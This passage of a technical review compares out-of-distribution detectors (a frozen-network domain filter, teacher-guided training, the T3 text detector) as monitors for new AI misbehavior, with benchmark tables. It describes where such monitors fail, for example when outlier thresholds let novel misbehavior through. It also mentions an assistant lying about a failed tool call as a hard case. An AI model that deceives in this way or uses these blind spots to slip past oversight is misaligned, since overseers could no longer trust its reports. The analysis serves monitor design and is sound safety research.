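If the constraint raised recall on withheld misbehavior without adding false alarms on harmless novelty, that would be good evidence for using it. If both rose, the researchers could raise the constrained guard's threshold until those false alarms matched the ordinary guard's, then compare recall again. If the advantage disappeared, that would mean the constraint had only made the guard more sensitive to novelty in general. If the improvement appeared only in the versions with a Gaussian process, a developer could change the output layer and leave the rest of the network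 alone.

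## Keeping pretrained features: a second detector or a teacher

A broadly pretrained network has many of the features that narrow training can lose, so a developer can try to keep using them instead of constraining the monitor's layers. Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed domain filtering, a second detector that uses a frozen network alongside the narrow classifier. Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed teacher-guided training, which uses a frozen network only during training. T3, the text detector from Ganguly and colleagues, uses only frozen features.

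### A frozen network as a filter

The domain filter runs each new image through a frozen copy of DINOv2 and measures the distance from its representation to that of the 50th-closest training image. If the distance exceeds a threshold $t_d$, the filter rejects the image as out-of-domain. Otherwise the image goes to an ordinary OOD detector, which uses the narrow classifier's own representation.

The threshold depends only on the training images. If $d_{50}(x)$ is the distance for image $x$, Yang and colleagues choose $t_d$ so that

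$$P\big(d_{50}(x) \le t_d \mid x \text{ in the training set}\big) = 0.99$$

They used the frozen network as a filter instead of averaging the two detectors' scores, because each detector is much worse than the other on one kind of image and would make the average less accurate there. The frozen network decides only the cases it scores as clearly unfamiliar.

The table shows the FPR@95 on foreign images and on held-out classes from the same domain, averaged over ten datasets, again excluding the rocks dataset.

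| Detector | Foreign images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 alone, nearest neighbor | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Trained ResNet-50, nearest neighbor | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| The same, with the filter | 2.5% | 64.3% |
| Trained ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| The same, with the filter | 11.8% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbor | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| The same, with the filter | 3.2% | 65.2% |

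Frozen DINOv2 is excellent at detecting foreign images but poor at detecting new classes. It learned from a huge variety of unlabeled pictures, so it presumably represents all colon tissue similarly and doesn't separate a new type from the familiar ones. Training on the tissue labels separates the types, which makes some new types easier to detect but makes the model less sensitive to foreign images. RoBERTa showed the same tradeoff between detecting new styles of text and detecting new classes.

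The tradeoff doesn't hold for every dataset. On pictures of clothing, frozen DINOv2 had a false positive rate of 65.6% on held-out classes, lower than the 79.0% for the trained ResNet-50 with nearest-neighbor distance. DINOv2 had apparently already learned to tell kinds of clothing apart during pretraining.

Adding the filter to the nearest-neighbor detector combines the strengths of the two networks, and it improved detection of foreign images in every split of every dataset. This supports Yang and colleagues' theory of feature collapse less strongly than they claim, because a good detector placed in front of the classifier would help whether the classifier had lost the relevant features or its score just didn't use them.

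They also tested whether DINOv2 recognizes foreign images only because it saw similar ones in pretraining. They used chest X-rays as the foreign images for the colon classifier, assuming that DINOv2 had seen neither X-rays nor microscope images of tissue. The false positive rate was 0.1%. This is reassuring, although the two kinds of image are fairly easy to tell apart.

The result for Mahalanobis distance is odd. If the filter rejects nearly all foreign images, the choice of detector after it should hardly matter, but FPR@95 is 11.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 2.5% with nearest neighbors. The published algorithm only outputs yes or no, but FPR@95 requires a score for every image, so the difference may come from how the evaluation ranked rejected images against the rest.

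### The false positive floor and the marble countertop

Because the filter is set to reject 1% of the training images, it should also reject about 1% of new images of familiar kinds, however good the detector behind it is. Some published rates are lower, such as 0.2% for colon tissue. That could happen if the evaluation also ranked the rejected images by score, but a deployed filter with a fixed threshold would not benefit from that ranking. In a monitor limited to 1% false alarms, as in MOOD, the filter would use the whole allowance before the guard model flagged anything.

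A developer can lower the floor to 0.1% by setting the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of training distances. With the ResNet-50 and nearest neighbors, this raised the average FPR@95 on foreign images from 2.5% to 7.7%, because the more lenient filter lets more of them through.

On the rocks dataset, the filter failed even at the 99th percentile, with a rate of 52.5% on foreign images, only slightly better than the 61.8% without a filter. The threshold set from the training images caused the failure, since frozen DINOv2 features alone reached 6.6% when the evaluation could place the threshold freely. This dataset has only 1,245 training images, so about a dozen of them determine where the top 1% begins. Outliers such as the marble countertop pushed the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue and 1.08 for food, and many foreign images fell below it. Rejecting 2% of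 the training images instead of 1% cut the rate to 27.9%.

Safe conversations vary far more than photographs of rocks, so a filter for a guard model could easily have the same problem. A few hundred strange but harmless conversations might push the threshold so high that most new misbehavior scores below it. A larger training set makes the percentile more stable without making the conversations less varied.

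### A teacher with the class directions removed

Teacher-guided training is meant to build the missing features into the classifier itself. The classifier, or student, learns to predict both its usual labels and part of the representation that the teacher, a frozen DINOv2, produces for each training image.

Let $u(x)$ be the teacher's representation, $\mu$ its average over the training images, and $\mu_c$ its average over class $c$. The differences $\mu_c - \mu$ give the directions that separate the classes on average. Yang and colleagues make these differences the columns of a matrix $U$ and project them out:

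$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P)\,(u(x)-\mu), \qquad P = U\,(U^\top U + \epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. For example, suppose the teacher has three features and two equally common classes have averages $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The overall average is $(2, 1, 0)$, and the classes differ only in the first feature. For an image at $(2.8, 1.6, -0.8)$, subtracting the average gives $(0.8, 0.6, -0.8)$. Removing the class direction leaves $(0, 0.6, -0.8)$, which is what the student has to predict.

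The prediction comes from a small extra network $h$ that reads the student's representation $z$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\right]$$

If the prediction in the example points along $(0, 1, 0)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. After training, the developer discards both the teacher and $h$.

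The student sees no foreign images in training. Subtracting $\mu$ also removes what all the training images share, so the target doesn't encode that an image shows tissue. The student learns to keep features that vary between tissue images, and the method works only if foreign images also differ in some of those features.

### Gains for ResNet-50 and DINOv2

Foreign images evidently differ in them. The numbers below are the FPR@95 before and after adding the teacher, averaged over eight datasets, this time including rocks.

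| Student and score | Foreign, before | Foreign, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbor | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, softmax confidence | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis distance | 22.3% | 21.5% | 68.3% | 64.2% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbor | 31.9% | 30.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
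| DINOv2, softmax confidence | 52.5% | 44.4% | 73.0% | 66.2% |

The teacher helps the ResNet-50 with both kinds of novelty. The 11-point gain on held-out classes may be somewhat too large, because the paper's results for the individual datasets average 68.4% before guidance, not 70.1%.

Over the same eight datasets, the filter with nearest neighbors averages fewer errors on foreign images than the teacher-guided ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance (9.0% compared with 13.9%), but more on held-out classes (71.2% compared with 59.1%). More than half of the filter's errors on foreign images come from the rocks dataset. The filter leaves the classifier's representation unchanged, so it can't help with new classes. The teacher changes that representation, and features that vary within one tissue type may also help to distinguish a new type.

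A fine-tuned DINOv2 gains much less from the teacher when scored by distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student gains little from a teacher with the same pretraining. That would explain why the extra loss adds nothing new, but not why the student lost so much of its original ability to detect foreign images. With Mahalanobis distance, the false positive rate on these images is 1.1% for the frozen teacher and 21.5% for the guided student.

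This may be because the loss doesn't require the features to stay large. It compares only directions, and $h$ can amplify a faint signal in $z$ before making its prediction. A student could therefore shrink a feature a hundredfold and still predict the teacher well. This kind of guidance discourages the student from erasing features but only weakly discourages it from shrinking them, and a distance score can miss a feature that has shrunk.

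The obvious teacher for a guard model is the language model it was fine-tuned from, but that would repeat the less successful DINOv2 case. A teacher from another model family would be closer to the ResNet-50 case, but would require running a second large model throughout training. A guard model has only two labels, so the projection would remove a single direction. The student would have to predict almost everything else the teacher represents, including topic and writing style, which are the differences most likely to cause false alarms.

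### Accuracy and the weight of the penalty

Guidance usually doesn't reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy on its own labels. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks, from 52.9% to 57.8% on food and from 90.0% to 92.4% on garbage. It changed by less than 0.2 points on colon tissue, kidney tissue, clothing and satellite images. On yoga poses it fell from 84.8% to 80.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that predicting the teacher's features may conflict with the fine distinctions between poses. These figures are the best of three runs, so the smallest changes mean little. For a guard model, a loss like the one on yoga could mean missing more of the misbehavior it was trained to catch.

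The penalty weight $\lambda$ is harder to set. The main experiments use 1.0, and the paper tries other values only on satellite images. The table gives FPR@95 for some of the scores.

| Penalty weight | Mahalanobis, foreign | Mahalanobis, held-out | Energy, foreign | ReAct, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 13.7% | 51.4% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 37.5% | 21.3% | 36.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 43.5% | 10.3% | 28.7% |
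| 1.5 | 1.8% | 42.8% | 23.1% | 14.8% |
| 2.0 | 4.8% | 48.7% | 19.8% | 14.6% |

Every weight beats ordinary training here, but the best one depends on the score and the kind of novelty. Mahalanobis distance does best on held-out classes at $\lambda = 0.5$ and on foreign images at 1.0 or 1.5. The energy score goes from 10.3% to 23.1% and then to 19.8%, which looks partly like noise between runs. A developer could withhold one known kind of misbehavior from training and tune $\lambda$ on it, though the best value for that kind may not suit others.

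### Learning what acceptable text looks like

T3 uses a reference set of safe text and three frozen embedding models, each of which turns a text into a vector meant to capture its meaning. It describes each new text by its position among the reference texts.

Around every text, T3 draws a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in its own set. As Ganguly and colleagues explain in their conference poster, it then computes four numbers:

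- **Precision:** whether the new text falls inside any reference text's ball.
- **Density:** how many reference balls contain the new text, scaled by $k$ and the size of the reference set.
- **Recall:** the fraction of reference texts inside the new text's own ball.
- **Coverage:** whether that ball contains any reference text at all.

Three embedding models give twelve numbers per text. T3 fits a simple density model, either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, to these numbers for safe text and flags any text whose numbers are unusual.

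Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures they publish are almost certainly miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate. In a test with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another test, with 600 toxic and 1,500 safe prompts, they report 22.17%, which is 133 out of 600. The table therefore lists these figures as miss rates. They are for the version of T3 that uses a support vector machine.

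| Harmful text | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace (HR) policy violations | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests about code | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| Offensive tweets (OffensEval) | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Cybersecurity violations | 98.2% | 6.2% |
| Social media violations | 96.2% | 14.9% |
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| Toxic prompts in OR-Bench | 93.4% | 25.2% |
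| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% |

On toxic prompts across 14 languages, AUROC stayed between 97.7% and 98.2%, while that of DuoGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples, ranged from 82.5% to 99.3%.

Most of these tests make T3's job easier than a monitor's. The safe test prompts come from general collections of instructions for chatbots, and the harmful ones from other sources, such as tweets. A detector that had only learned to tell an instruction from a tweet would score well. The language tests also don't report false alarms on harmless German or Japanese, so they can't show whether T3 reacts to the toxicity or to the language. MOOD's Swahili test measures this, and the detector that used the guard model's activations failed it badly.

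OR-Bench is fairer because its safe prompts come from the same benchmark as the toxic ones and were written to sound dangerous. T3 learned from 3,500 of these safe prompts and missed a quarter of the toxic ones at a 5% false alarm rate. Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the dataset behind MOOD's prompts, treating the response people preferred as safe and the other as harmful. Neither T3 nor any other method they tried did better than chance. The test is harsh, since a less preferred response isn't necessarily harmful and some preferred ones contain profanity. It is also the only test in which just the assistant's reply differs between safe and harmful examples, as it does when an assistant lies about a tool call.

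*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) makes a similar objection to safety scores based on embeddings. A detector can learn from safe examples where safe text lies in the embedding space, but not in which direction text becomes less safe. The paper recommends controlling for differences between prompts and testing at a threshold fixed on separate data.

T3 is also harder to deploy because two of its four statistics, recall and coverage, depend on the other texts in the test batch. Both use a ball around the new text that grows with the distance to its neighbors in the batch. In a batch full of similar harmful prompts, each prompt has close neighbors, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference text, and T3 flags it easily. If the same prompt arrives among ordinary traffic, its neighbors are farther away, so its ball is larger and more likely to contain safe reference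 text. On four benchmarks, T3 missed less than 2% of harmful text with all four statistics. With only precision and density, which it can compute for a single text, it missed between 21% and 35%.

### What each method costs

The domain filter runs a second network on every input and searches the stored training representations for neighbors. The search takes little compute compared with running a language model. For 100,000 conversations with 4,096 features each, the stored vectors take about 0.8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Running the second network takes more compute than the search. If a guard model's filter uses the original language model, every conversation needs a second pass through a model of the same size. A smaller embedding model would need less compute but might represent less of what matters.

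Teacher-guided training moves the extra computation to the training stage, where the teacher has to process every batch. The finished monitor is no slower than an ordinary one.

T3 runs three small embedding models. Ganguly and colleagues found that it took 69 milliseconds to process a batch of eight responses on one graphics card, compared with 677 for Llama Guard. When they ran T3 every 20 tokens while a model was writing, generation took 1.5% longer with 500 prompts and 6.0% longer with 5,000. That model had only 125 million parameters, so the percentage increase should be smaller with a large one.

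All three methods depend on what a network learned in pretraining, so a developer can't assume that switching to a newer or larger frozen model will preserve a detector's performance. When T3 used a larger embedding model with four billion parameters, its miss rate on offensive tweets rose from 2.0% to 41.1%. With eight billion parameters, it was 39.8%. Ganguly and colleagues emphasize that older detectors did even worse with these embeddings.

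False alarms could also undo the benefit. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes another detector that learns only from safe examples, and warns that harmless inputs unlike those examples can trigger it. An operator tired of such alarms may loosen the threshold and let more unsafe text through. The paper advises against replacing a supervised detector with one of this kind.

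### Is new misbehavior a foreign image or a new class?

A domain filter for a guard model would probably flag a jailbreak written in a strange code, just as an image filter flags a digit among tissue images. It would be less likely to flag a lie about a failed tool call if the training data include many honest reports of tool calls. Such a lie is more like a new type of tissue, which all the image methods detect poorly.

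The guided ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 95.6% on foreign images and 77.6% on held-out classes. As a rough estimate, if the scores followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch about 53% of the foreign images and 10% of the images from held-out classes. Without the teacher, the detector would catch about 7% of the held-out images, so guidance helps but leaves most of them undetected.

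The tradeoff may be less severe for language models than for DINOv2. Pretraining text includes lying, flattery and insecure code, whereas DINOv2's training didn't require it to distinguish tissue types. Liu and colleagues found that a large pretrained LLaMA model was already fairly good at recognizing new kinds of request. But in MOOD, adding pretrained activations barely improved the guard model.

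The MOOD result doesn't show how well a filter would work, because a confident output from the guard model could cancel a high distance in MOOD's combined score but couldn't cancel a filter's flag. A filter on pretrained activations might therefore catch some of the tool-call deception that the combined score missed. It might also flag honest tool calls if the training data contain few of them. To stop these false alarms, the developer would add honest tool calls to the filter's reference set, and a lie about a failed call would then once again be a new class in a familiar domain.
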